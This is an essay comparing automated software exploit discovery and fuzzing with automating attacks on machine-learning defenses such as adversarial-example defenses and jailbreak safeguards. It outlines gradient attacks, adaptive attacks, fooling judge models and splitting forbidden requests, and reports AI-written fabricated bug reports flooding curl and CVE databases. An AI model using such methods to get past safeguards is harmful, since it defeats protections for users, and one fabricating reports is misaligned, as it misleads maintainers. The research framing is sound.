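# Automated exploit generation and fuzzing as precedents for automating attacks on machine learning defenses

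## Programs, learned defenses and the argument from precedent

Software security deals with how attackers misuse programs and how to stop them, and much of the work is finding the flaws that let attackers in. For a long time, specialists did this by reading code and testing programs by hand. Between 1990 and 2016, researchers automated much of this search. They built fuzzers, which run a program on very many generated inputs and check for failures, and symbolic execution tools, which run a program on unknowns instead of values and then solve for an input that reaches a chosen point in the program. Some systems also turned the flaws they found into working attacks. In August 2016, seven such systems attacked and repaired programs without human help in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA.

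Machine learning has a similar problem, with a shorter history. A *learned defense* is a machine learning model, or a component added to one, meant to keep behaving correctly under attack. Researchers have proposed many learned defenses, and others have broken most of them, usually by working out a separate attack for each. Software security suggests a way to automate that work too, but how well it would carry over depends on how similar learned defenses are to programs.

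### Programs

A program's input is the data it takes in from outside, such as a file, a typed address or a network message. *Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines a *vulnerability* as a "security flaw, glitch, or weakness found in software code" that an attacker could use. An *exploit* is an input that uses the vulnerability to make the program do something the attacker chose.

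MITRE's *CWE-787*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a program that takes an internet address from the user, looks up the matching host name, and copies the name into a buffer, a block of memory reserved for it. The buffer holds 64 bytes, and the program does not check that the name fits. If an attacker supplies an address with a very long host name, the program overwrites whatever lies past the end of the buffer. Writing to memory outside the intended space in this way is called *memory corruption*.

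The effect depends on which bytes are overwritten. The program may simply crash. But the overwritten bytes may also include a return address, which tells the program where to continue once the current function finishes. An attacker who controls those bytes can make the program run other code. Depending on the input, the same missing check can therefore cause a crash or a takeover, and checking the length before copying prevents both.

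Crashes are far more common than exploits that take control of a program. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes running Mayhem, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, on all 37,391 programs then available for the Debian operating system. Mayhem produced 2.6 million crashes, which were traced to 13,875 distinct new bugs. From these bugs it built 250 exploits that opened a command shell, about one for every 55 bugs.

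### Learned defenses

A *classifier* is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a photograph to "cat" or "dog". It does this with a long calculation on the pixel values. Training on labelled examples sets the constants in this calculation, called weights. No programmer wrote them, so there is no counterpart to the missing length check that someone could find and fix.

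Engineers train a classifier by adjusting its weights to reduce the *loss*, a number that is large when the classifier's answer is wrong. They use the *gradient* of the loss, a list of slopes that show how fast the loss rises as each number in the calculation rises. An attacker can use the slopes for the pixels, rather than the weights, to alter an image so that the loss increases.

The result is an *adversarial example*, an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual limit on the change, which is that the distance between the altered input x′ and the original x must be at most some small ε, the *perturbation bound*. In image work the distance is often the largest change to any single pixel, and *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 8/255 as an example of a simple bound.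 Digital images commonly store each color of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each number up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range. The picture normally looks the same to a person.

The bound makes the problem finite, though that helps less than one might hope. A small image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colors contains 3,072 numbers. With 17 permitted values for each, the count of candidate images runs to nearly 3,800 digits. Sampling at random does not get far either. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, as Carlini and colleagues point out. An attacker has to search with some sense of direction, which the gradient provides. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write the standard procedure, projected gradient descent,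 as a repeated step:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)) )

Here xᵢ is the current version of the image, y its true label, L the loss and ∇L the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, and α sets how far to move. Proj moves any value outside the bound back to its edge. After perhaps a thousand rounds, the attacker checks whether the classifier gives a wrong label.

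Computing that gradient requires *white-box access*, meaning the attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the rest of the defense. Granting the attacker this access follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. A defender may still keep something small and replaceable secret, such as a key or a random number drawn afresh for each input.

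Researchers usually score a defense by its *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, and an attack finds adversarial examples within the bound for 400 of those 900. Robust accuracy under that attack is 50%. A better attack might reduce it to 10%, so the true robust accuracy can be lower than the measured figure but not higher. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, and can only do so by trying hard to find one and failing.

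Researchers also disagree about how much the score matters outside the laboratory. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users and concluded that most relevant attackers cannot make small changes to individual pixels, and that nothing would limit them to small changes if they could. Researchers still study the bounded problem despite this criticism, mainly because it is so well defined. A model that fails it will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too, but passing it is little evidence that the model would withstand them.

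Most defenses against adversarial examples belong to one of three types, according to Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark for language-model agents that attack such defenses:

- *Adversarial training* puts adversarial examples into the training data with their correct labels.
- *Detection* adds a separate classifier that tries to recognize adversarial inputs and reject them.
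- *Input purification* processes the image first, in the hope of removing the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier.

Adversarial training has held up better than other machine learning defenses. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as still robust in practice, but also reports that it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and works poorly on larger models and against kinds of attack not used in training.

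Each type of defense changes what an attacker has to do. The step above only tries to fool a classifier. When a defense uses detection, the altered image must also get past the detector, so the attacker needs a loss that accounts for both. Some defenses produce gradients that don't help the attacker. An *adaptive attack* is designed against one particular defense with knowledge of how it works, and researchers now regard it as the only very informative kind of test.

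Language models are also learned defenses when their developers train them to refuse harmful requests or put a filter model in front of them. An input that gets past such safeguards is a jailbreak. The definitions used for images fit jailbreaks poorly. Rando and colleagues point out that the attacker may type anything, so there is no natural ε, and that "harmful" has no formal definition to replace "misclassified".

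### The argument

The argument from precedent runs as follows.

1. Finding flaws in software was handwork for experts.
2. Machines took over much of it because five conditions held: checkable success, visible progress, solvable structure, portable tools and usable results.
3. Attacking learned defenses is still largely handwork for experts.
4. The same five conditions hold for learned defenses.
5. So machines can take over the attacking of learned defenses in the same way.

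There is little reason to doubt the first premise. On the day of the Cyber Grand Challenge final, DARPA (2016) described finding and countering bugs as "still effectively artisanal". Brumley compares a hacker known as Loki, who earned $145,000 at a 2016 contest by breaking into three fully patched web browsers, with Mayhem, whose costs on Debian were 28 cents per new bug and $21 per exploit. The comparison is uneven because Loki's figure is prize money and Mayhem's are computing costs, and because a current browser is a much harder target than the average Debian program. It still shows that automation made it possible to attack many programs for very little money.

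The claim that machines took over much of the search is also fairly safe. *AIJon* (2026) reports that projects as large as the Linux kernel and the Chromium browser now use fuzzing to catch bugs before they reach users, with few or no false alarms and minimal human effort. Machines did not take over the whole search, though. Mayhem looked only for the classes of vulnerability that people had programmed into it, and in Brumley's account inventing new classes remained a human strength.

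The five conditions need exact statements, since everything turns on whether they carry over.

- *Checkable success.* An *exploit condition* is the stated test that decides whether an attack has succeeded, and an *oracle* is the procedure that applies the test to one run of the target. Success is checkable when a machine can act as the oracle and errs so rarely that nobody has to review each result.
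- *Visible progress.* Progress is visible when measurements from a failed attempt show whether it came nearer to success than other failed attempts. The search can then keep the better attempts and build on them.
- *Solvable structure.* A target has solvable structure when a tool can translate its workings into equations or logical constraints and solve them exactly. The answer is either an input that produces the chosen behavior or a proof that no such input exists.
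- *Portable tools.* A tool is portable when it works on many targets with little adjustment by hand. The effort of building it then pays off over all of them.
- *Usable results.* Results are usable when they let a defender repair the target or estimate the risk that remains. Results that allow neither help only the attacker.

The second premise is weakest at the word "because", which makes a causal claim about a single history using conditions picked out in hindsight. Not all five conditions were fully present in that history. The earliest fuzzer, from 1990, sent streams of random characters to programs. Black-box fuzzers like this one have access only to a program's inputs and outputs, as Manès, Han and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*. They still found bugs, with no view of partial progress and without solving anything. Portability was also uneven.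 Fuzzers moved easily from program to program, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, describe the classical tools for building exploits as "coach-built solutions" that rarely transferred from one type of vulnerability to another.

It seems better, then, to treat the conditions as matters of degree, each of which made automation easier or more widely applicable. An automated attack may still break a learned defense that lacks one of them. Automation might also succeed in a different way, for instance through agents that read a defense's paper and code much as an expert would. Machines could then do the work, but not "in the same way", and software security would have been the wrong model.

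The third premise had stronger support in 2020 than it has now. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses from leading conferences by studying each one individually. Nearly all of these defenses had already been tested against adaptive attacks by their own designers. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Automatic tests did exist, such as AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that runs without tuning, but a fixed set cannot adapt to a new defense. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of the main robustness benchmark. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, by Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), partly automated the adaptation. It broke known adaptive attacks into reusable parts and had a program search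 for good combinations, but left the invention of new attacks to people. On 24 defenses the tool did about as well as AutoAttack or better, and for ten of them it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples.

The evidence for language models is mixed. Rando and colleagues hold that the best attacks often come from human experts and that optimization cannot find them. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, report the opposite tendency on a public platform where 1,674 users attacked language models in 30 challenges. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. But users chose whether to automate, and those who write scripts are probably better at security puzzles to begin with. The researchers also classified any session with more than 1,000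 requests as automated, so some of the gap may reflect persistence.

*Claudini* (2026) challenges the premise most directly. Its language-model agents wrote attack algorithms that beat more than 30 earlier ones, mostly by recombining parts of them. Those earlier algorithms were also automated, so the result does not show whether the agents would beat a skilled person.

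## How a machine can tell that an attack on a program has worked

A fuzzer can easily run a program ten million times, which produces too many results for anyone to read, so an automated procedure has to pick out the runs that matter. How well it can do that depends on the exploit condition. The conditions that suit a machine best, which may be called *crisp*, have five properties.

- *The answer is yes or no.* Nobody has to interpret a score.
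- *The check is cheap.* It adds little to the time that the run itself takes.
- *False alarms are very rare.* A test that wrongly reports success once in 10,000 runs produces 1,000 false reports in ten million.
- *The test is the same for every target.* Nobody has to write a new one for each program.
- *Accidents don't satisfy it.* "The program prints an error message" is a poor condition, because any typing mistake can meet it. Suppose instead that the tester hides a random 32-bit number in the program's memory and the attacker has to produce it. A blind guess works about once in 4.3 billion tries. The Cyber Grand Challenge accepted one kind of proof of vulnerability on much the same principle.

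Few real tests have all five properties in full. The first one that fuzzers used comes close.

### Crashes

The operating system gives each program certain regions of memory. If the program tries to access an address outside them, the processor raises a fault and the operating system normally ends the program. A fuzzer only has to detect this abnormal ending, which takes almost no computation and requires no knowledge of what the program is for. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call this an *implicit oracle*, meaning one that relies on general knowledge valid for nearly all programs. They note exceptions, such as software built to find crashes, for which crashing may be correct behavior.

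A crash is weak evidence of what an attacker could gain, since few of the bugs behind Mayhem's crashes led to working exploits. This matters less to someone repairing programs, because most of those bugs deserve fixing anyway. Flaws that cause no crash are a bigger problem. A program that reads or writes past the end of a buffer often reaches other memory that it is allowed to use, so the processor raises no fault.

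Heartbleed was a flaw of this type in OpenSSL, a library that many web servers use to encrypt connections. A client could send a short "heartbeat" message and claim that it was much longer. The server replied with as many bytes as the client had claimed, taking the extra ones from whatever came next in its memory. It sent out private data and kept running. The flaw entered OpenSSL with a March 2012 release and stayed there for two years before anyone made it public.

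### AddressSanitizer

*AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) describes a Google tool that exposes memory errors by stopping the program at the first bad access.

1. When the compiler builds the program, it inserts a check before each read or write of memory.
2. The tool sets aside one-eighth of the address space as *shadow memory*, with one shadow byte for every eight bytes of ordinary memory. A shadow byte of 0 means that the program may use all eight bytes. A value from 1 to 7 means that it may use only that many, counted from the start, and a negative value means that it may use none.
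3. The tool places forbidden strips, called *redzones*, around the program's data objects and gives them negative shadow values.
4. When the program gives back a block of memory, the tool marks the whole block as forbidden and delays its reuse. This exposes *use-after-free* errors, in which a program goes on using memory that it has already given back.

The inserted check finds the right shadow byte with simple arithmetic:

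shadow address = ⌊address / 8⌋ + offset

The brackets mean rounding down, and the offset is a constant for each type of computer. Take a buffer of 13 bytes, numbered 0 to 12, that starts at a multiple of eight. Its first shadow byte is 0, its second is 5, and the ones after that are negative. Byte 12 is the fifth in the second group of eight, so the program may read it. Byte 13 is the sixth, so if the program tries to read it, the check finds that 6 is greater than 5, prints a report and ends the program. Without the tool, the program would usually read the byte and continue.

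On a standard set of benchmark programs, AddressSanitizer's checks made programs 73% slower on average and more than tripled their memory use. LLVM's documentation now lists a typical slowdown of twofold. The older tool Valgrind made programs about 20 times slower, a serious problem when a fuzzer needs millions of runs. In its first ten months of regular use on the Chromium browser, AddressSanitizer detected more than 300 previously unknown bugs, including 210 use-after-free errors in dynamically allocated memory.

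Serebryany and colleagues state that the tool has no false positives, so a report is very strong evidence of a memory error. It produced some during development, when the compiler sometimes read four bytes at once from a three-byte object for speed. The tool reported the harmless extra byte until the developers changed the compiler's behavior. The tool still misses some errors, so the absence of a report is much weaker evidence that a program has none. An access can jump over a redzone into another valid object, and a program can use freed memory so late that the allocator has already reused the block.

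Böck (2015), in *How Heartbleed could've been found*, tested a fuzzer combined with a sanitizer on the last OpenSSL version that contained Heartbleed. Böck wrote a small program that connected two copies of OpenSSL to each other, and used the fuzzer AFL to alter the first message. After about six hours, AddressSanitizer stopped the program. Its report listed the function that handles heartbeats and showed an attempt to read 32,768 bytes that ran past the end of a 17,736-byte block. Without AddressSanitizer, the overrun would normally not have crashed OpenSSL, so a fuzzer that detected only crashes would probably have discarded the input.

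An obvious weakness of the experiment is that Böck knew there was a flaw to find. Böck tried not to use that knowledge, but also doubts that AFL was mature enough in early 2014 to have found the flaw so easily.

### Exploits as programs for a weird machine

A sanitizer can show that a memory error happened, but not that an attacker could use it. *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) formally describes the difference between an error and an exploitable one.

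Dullien's account starts with the machine the programmer meant to build, which is a finite set of states with rules for which input leads from one state to another. The actual program imitates that machine on a general-purpose computer, which has far more states than this requires. Some of the computer's states correspond to states of the intended machine, and others occur briefly during transitions between them. Dullien calls the rest *weird states*. For example, a computer is in a weird state when an attacker has just changed a return address to a value of their choosing.

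The program's code then keeps applying steps meant for valid data to data that is no longer valid, and each new input triggers another such step. An attacker can therefore choose a series of inputs much as a programmer chooses a series of instructions. Dullien calls the resulting accidental computer a *weird machine*. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that violates a security property of the intended machine. A *security property* is a statement about the intended machine's states, inputs and outputs that its specification requires to be true.

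Dullien's example is a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under a password, and gives up a secret only to someone who sends the right password. Passwords are 32-bit numbers. The security property is that an attacker who sends n messages has at most this chance of obtaining somebody else's secret:

P(success) ≤ n / 2³²

This is the chance of guessing the password. Dullien then lets the attacker flip one bit of the server's memory once, at any moment, and compares two versions of the server.

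The first version keeps its records in linked lists, where each record contains the position of the next. The attacker flips a bit in one of these positions, and the server then reads records from slightly wrong positions in memory. It treats one of the attacker's stored values as a password, then "frees" a record that doesn't exist, which overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can work out. The attacker sends that number and receives the secret. Dullien proves that the flipped bit gives no significant advantage against the second version, which keeps its records in a plain array. An attacker without the flipped bit could get the same outputs with at most 10,000 more messages.

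A machine could judge an attack by checking whether the program entered a weird state or violated a security property. AddressSanitizer checks for one large class of weird states, and it works on almost any program because hardly any program is meant to read past the end of a buffer. Security properties differ from program to program, and somebody has to state them. The attack on the linked lists never diverts the server to other code, so even a test for complete takeovers would miss it.

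Experts have a poor record of judging which memory errors matter. Dullien lists examples that large parts of the security community considered useless to attackers until someone exploited them: flaws in the mail server Sendmail and the web server Apache, and random bit flips caused by faulty hardware. This is a good reason to treat any memory error as a vulnerability in practice, which makes the sanitizer's simple test useful even though it doesn't assess an error's consequences.

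### Flaws that involve no bad memory access

Many serious flaws never touch forbidden memory. Three examples are enough to show how the crisp test fails.

Suppose an online shop lets customers view their invoices, but its program doesn't check who is asking. A customer changes the invoice number in the web address and sees a stranger's invoice. The program has run exactly as written, and its output would have been correct if the stranger had asked for it. A machine can recognize the flaw only if someone tells it who may see what. The tester can then log in as one customer, request another's invoice and look for the second customer's name in the reply. This test takes little effort and gives a yes-or-no answer, but the rule works for only one shop.

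A timing leak is harder to detect. A program may compare a password with the stored one letter by letter and stop at the first difference. It always gives the right answer, but it takes slightly longer when more of the first letters are correct, so an attacker can work out the password one letter at a time. Barr and colleagues count running time among the things an oracle may observe, along with power use and heat. A machine can therefore test for the leak, but noise means the test needs many runs. If one more correct letter adds 10 nanoseconds, and single measurements vary by about 1,000, the tester needs some 180,000 runs of each guess before the difference reaches three standard errors. At that threshold, chance still produces a false alarm in about one comparison out of 370.

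The last case is a program that returns a wrong result. OpenSSL's function BN_mod_exp raises one number to the power of another and takes the remainder after dividing by a third, an operation that public-key cryptography depends on. For some inputs, the function returned a wrong number without crashing, and a wrong number several hundred digits long is hard to distinguish from the correct one.

### The oracle problem and partial remedies

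Software testers faced this difficulty long before anyone fuzzed for vulnerabilities. Barr and colleagues define the *oracle problem* as the challenge of distinguishing a system's correct behavior on a given input from behavior that may be incorrect. They point out that nearly four decades of research had produced many advances in generating test inputs, but none that helped to check the results.

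They also distinguish two ways in which an oracle can fail. Their oracle accepts good behavior and rejects bad. It is *sound* if everything it accepts is good, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is good. By these definitions, AddressSanitizer is complete as a test for memory errors, because it raises no false alarms, but it isn't sound, because it misses some errors. For an automated search, missing some errors is better than raising false alarms, because a missed flaw means one fewer finding, whereas people have to spend time sorting out false alarms.

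Where no general test exists, *differential testing* compares two programs that should give the same answer. If they disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong. Böck found the BN_mod_exp flaw this way, by comparing OpenSSL with another cryptographic library, libgcrypt. The blog of Böck's Fuzzing Project explains that he added an assertion, a line of code that stops the program when a stated condition fails, to check that the two results matched. An ordinary fuzzer could then detect a wrong number just as it detects a crash.

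Differential testing requires a second implementation, and it can miss a bug if both programmers misread the standard in the same way. When the two programs disagree, the test doesn't show which one is wrong.

*Metamorphic testing* needs only one program, which it runs several times on related inputs. The tester may not know the correct output for any single input but can know how the outputs should relate. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program p that computes eˣ. Since eᵃ · e⁻ᵃ = 1 for every a, the product p(0.3) · p(−0.3) should be 1, apart from rounding. The test is only partial, because a program that computed powers of 2 by mistake would also pass it.

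Relations of this type can also cover the invoice and the password. The same request from two accounts should not return the same private invoice, and two wrong passwords should take equally long to reject. But somebody has to think of the relation and know that it should hold. Barr and colleagues call the automatic discovery of such relations the biggest challenge in the method. When no artifact can serve as an oracle, a human tester has to do so.

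### Where checking is easy and where it is not

Having a good test for a flaw affects whether people look for it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it had used to look for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe mainly memory-safety flaws and give four reasons for this focus, roughly in order of priority. First, critical software is mostly written in languages, such as C and C++, that permit these errors. Second, people have already removed the easy errors from this heavily audited code, so the rest are a good test of a model's ability. Third, memory errors are particularly easy to verify. Fourth, the team had long experience exploiting them, which made its checking faster.

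Verification ranks only third on that list, but it greatly affected the results. The team had earlier sent the Firefox browser project 112 bugs found by an older model, Opus 4.6, and all of them proved real. The team had also seen no false positives from Mythos Preview in FFmpeg, a video library. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to having "a perfect crash oracle" in AddressSanitizer. Language models are known to invent plausible details, but here the sanitizer filtered them out before a person saw them. These results give little indication of how many false reports the model would produce for missing permission checks.

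Even for memory errors, the sanitizer could not measure how serious each one was. Anthropic hired security professionals to validate reports by hand before it sent them out. In 198 reviewed reports, their severity ratings matched the model's exactly 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time.

The project behind curl, a file-transfer tool and library with perhaps thirty billion installations, received vulnerability reports without such a filter. It began paying rewards for them in 2019, which led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), curl's founder, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that more than 15% of reports in earlier years described real vulnerabilities, but that fewer than 5% did in 2025, when AI-written reports arrived in large numbers. He tried several remedies. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reporters had to declare whether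 they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users opened new accounts. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

Some of these false reports concerned a kind of flaw that a machine can check. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one that described a crash and included a debugger session and the contents of the processor's registers. The function named as the cause did not exist, and the crash did not happen. A clear condition for success is useful only when the claim comes in a form that a machine can test. A sanitizer can't run a prose description, but if the reporter had supplied an input that was supposed to cause the crash, a computer could have tested the claim in moments.

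The problem extends beyond curl. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, reports that Google froze its reward program for open-source software amid a flood of poorly researched AI reports. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 catalogued vulnerabilities from a single repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. Those 54 had still reached the US government's official vulnerability database.

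From about March 2026, the false reports at curl largely gave way to detailed, competent, mostly AI-assisted ones, which soon arrived at a rate of more than one a day. People still had to decide whether a real bug was also a vulnerability, and this was now the hard part. Stenberg (2026) sorted one batch of 45 AI findings and judged that 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one proposed a fix that would have created the flaw it warned of. About 11% were vulnerabilities. The distinction can be difficult even for Stenberg, who knows the code best. In a weekly message to curl's followers (Stenberg, April 2026), he mentions confirming a vulnerability one Friday and then deciding that it was just a bug. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer.

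One response is to check findings before reporting them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. This saves maintainers from sorting the findings themselves, but someone else still has to do it.

How clear-cut the exploit condition is therefore depends heavily on the class of flaw and, for several classes, on the tools engineers have built. Before AddressSanitizer, widely used tools such as Valgrind could not detect most overruns of buffers on the stack, where functions keep their local variables. *AddressSanitizer/ThreadSanitizer for Linux Kernel and userspace* (Serebryany and Vyukov, 2013) presents a companion tool for *data races*, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once without coordinating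 and at least one of them changes it. Such errors often appear only as rare failures that nobody can reproduce. In each case engineers found a rule that nearly every program should obey and a way to check it with little computation while the program ran. No one has found such a rule for permissions, since who may read an invoice depends on what the shop's owners decided.

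## What counts as a successful attack on a learned defense

One objection to automating attacks on learned defenses is that nothing in them corresponds to a crash, so a machine cannot tell when it has succeeded. This objection runs together four questions:

- *Checking.* Can a machine tell whether one particular attack input worked?
- *Meaning.* Does the formal test match what people care about?
- *Counting.* How many successful inputs does it take to break a defense?
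- *Gaming.* Can an attack pass the test without achieving what the test is for?

For memory errors in programs, success is fairly easy to judge. AddressSanitizer checks each run, nearly every memory error deserves fixing, a single error is enough, and it is hard to trigger a report without a real error. Similar conditions mostly hold for attacks on agents that act through software tools, but they hold less consistently for image classifiers and poorly for language models trained to refuse harmful requests.

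### The test for images

For an image x with true label y, an altered version x′ is a successful attack on a classifier f under the usual bound ε if both of these hold:

maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε  and  f(x′) ≠ y

A computer can check this with one subtraction for each number in the image and one run of the classifier. The test is the same for every defense, with two exceptions. If a detector can reject images, x′ also has to get past it. If the defense draws random numbers, the same image may receive different labels on different runs, so the tester has to repeat the run and decide what error rate counts as failure.

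AutoAdvExBench is a benchmark for language-model agents that attack image defenses. An agent receives 1,000 images and must return altered versions within a set bound. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the bound is 8/255 for the photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for the handwritten digits in MNIST. Carlini and colleagues call the benchmark "entirely mechanistically verifiable". They argue that most benchmarks measure a proxy because no machine can measure the real goal. For example, an agent's skill as a software engineer is hard to measure, so researchers count the simple coding issues it resolves. An attacker of image defenses wants misclassified images, which a computer can count directly.

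However, the test can count errors that the attack did not cause. The benchmark's defenses average 85.8% accuracy on unaltered images, so an attacker who returns every image unchanged would be credited with success on about 14% of them. Counting only the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack fixes this problem.

### What the perturbation bound leaves out

The formula compares the classifier's output with the label of the original image. This assumes that the label is still correct for the altered image, which the bound is supposed to guarantee.

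A handwritten 4 whose upper tips almost touch can be turned into a 9 by closing the gap between them. If the gap has a brightness of 0.2 and the strokes beside it 0.8, MNIST's bound of 0.3 lets an attacker set both to 0.5, which erases the gap. If the classifier then labels the image 9, the attack counts as a success, although many people would also read a 9. The bound of 8/255 used for photographs would only reduce the contrast from 0.60 to about 0.54, so doubtful labels should be much rarer there.

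The bound also excludes changes that hardly anyone would notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of shifting a picture sideways by one pixel. The shift changes pixels along the edges between dark and bright areas by much of their range, which puts the picture far outside the usual bound. They also point out that, of two images at the same mathematical distance from an original, one can look nearly untouched and the other badly damaged.

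Like Evtimov and colleagues, they object mainly that few real attackers face such a limit. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could detect, and they found no compelling example. The attackers they describe have other constraints:

- Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to evade automatic copyright detection, but the viewers will tolerate odd cropping.
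- A spammer can compose an image from scratch, provided that it carries the advertisement.
- An author of malware can rewrite the program freely as long as it still does its job.
- Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes far less skill than designing a subtle perturbation.

Each constraint would need its own test. Researchers can automatically check whether malware still works by running it in isolation, but they cannot easily automate a check of whether viewers still enjoy the match. The perturbation bound avoids the need for such tests, and Rando and colleagues value it because it lets researchers compare methods.

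### How many images break a defense

One working exploit shows that a program is vulnerable, but one adversarial image shows very little about a learned defense, because classifiers also mislabel some ordinary images and few researchers claim that their defenses are perfect. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, and someone has to decide how low it must fall before the defense counts as broken.

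Carlini and colleagues prefer not to decide what counts as a successful attack. They recommend plotting the robust accuracy of every defense in the benchmark, in sorted order. When a single number is "absolutely necessary", they suggest reporting the average robust accuracy, along with the number of defenses whose accuracy the attacker reduced to less than half of what it was on unaltered images.

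Requiring an attack to cut a defense's accuracy by more than half is arbitrary. If a defense classifies 90% of unaltered images correctly, an attack that lowers its accuracy to 44% succeeds but one that lowers it to 46% fails, a difference of only 20 images in 1,000. The threshold also doesn't account for what the designers claimed. A result of 46% refutes a claim of 85% robust accuracy but only modestly corrects a claim of 50%. Comparing the result with the claim seems fairer, though it would favor designers who claim little.

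The count can also mislead because, as Carlini and colleagues caution, a success in their benchmark does not definitively break the published defense. They may have run a simplified version of it or chosen poor settings.

### The argument that language models are worse off

Rando and colleagues think that research on large language models (LLMs) has lost even this imperfect test. Their paper on adversarial machine learning (ML) is subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". Their argument about definition and measurement is roughly as follows.

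1. A classifier has one task, which makes a wrong answer easy to define. A language model has no single task. Its attackers try to obtain "harmful" text, and what counts as harmful depends on the context and on the developer's policies.
2. A bound makes sense for images because the correct answer depends on the input. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack. Harmful text is unwanted whatever the input was, so there is no original to stay close to. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it.
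3. Without a definition of harm, researchers leave the decision to a judge model. Judge models do worse than people, and attackers can fool them. A defense that filters outputs with something similar to the judge may also score almost perfectly while failing wherever the judge fails.
4. A defense has to leave the model useful, since a model that refuses every request is safe but worthless. Usefulness over an open-ended range of tasks is also hard to measure.
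5. Many important models run on their developers' servers and change without notice, so other researchers cannot repeat a measurement.
6. The field therefore cannot tell reliably whether its attacks and defenses are improving.

Rando and colleagues also present four opposing views. One is that the problems seem harder only because researchers have stopped studying toy versions. Researchers could have put limits on jailbreaks too, for example by allowing the attacker only a fixed-length prefix, but most chose to study realistic attackers. Rando and colleagues do not really rebut this argument.

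Some argue that jailbreaks should be easier to define than adversarial images, because some outputs, such as instructions for making explosives, should never appear in any context. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions, which makes it hard to define or test what a model must never output. Others argue that several layers of safeguards could make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems protect users, but object that their complexity and secrecy keep outsiders from testing them properly. Some researchers also see progress because newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of the average attack, but that the worst case has barely improved.

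Their premise about harm matters most for automation, and it is weaker than it looks. People can apply a word consistently without formally defining it. A tester can choose plainly harmful requests and then ask only whether the model fulfilled them, which avoids defining harm in general. People agree fairly well on that narrower question. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, used a collection of 400 answers that three annotators had sorted into failed, partial and successful jailbreaks. Their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had pairs of volunteers label two small samples using six categories. The pairs chose the same category 85% of the time on one sample and 79% on the other.

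People can therefore act as a reasonable but imperfect oracle. The practical issue is how closely a machine can match them, and two kinds of answer are especially troublesome.

### Repeated text and useless answers

Suppose an attacker pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it. Any test based only on the output would classify the response as harmful, but the attacker already had the text. Rando and colleagues call such attacks trivial and note that no clear standard excludes them. A refusal can also be misclassified as harmful when it restates the request in detail before declining it.

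A tester can add a rule that text the attacker supplied doesn't count. JailbreakRadar, one of the six automatic evaluators that Mu compared, requires an answer to contribute something beyond repeating the prompt. This rules out exact copies, but it is harder to apply when the model translates the attacker's passage, corrects its mistakes or fills in a missing step, because someone has to decide how much of the result is new and whether the new part helps.

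The opposite problem occurs when the model agrees to help but gives vague or false instructions that would never work. Whether this counts as a success depends on what the tester wants to know. The defense failed to make the model refuse, but the attacker gained nothing. Similarly, a fuzzer can crash a program without producing a working exploit.

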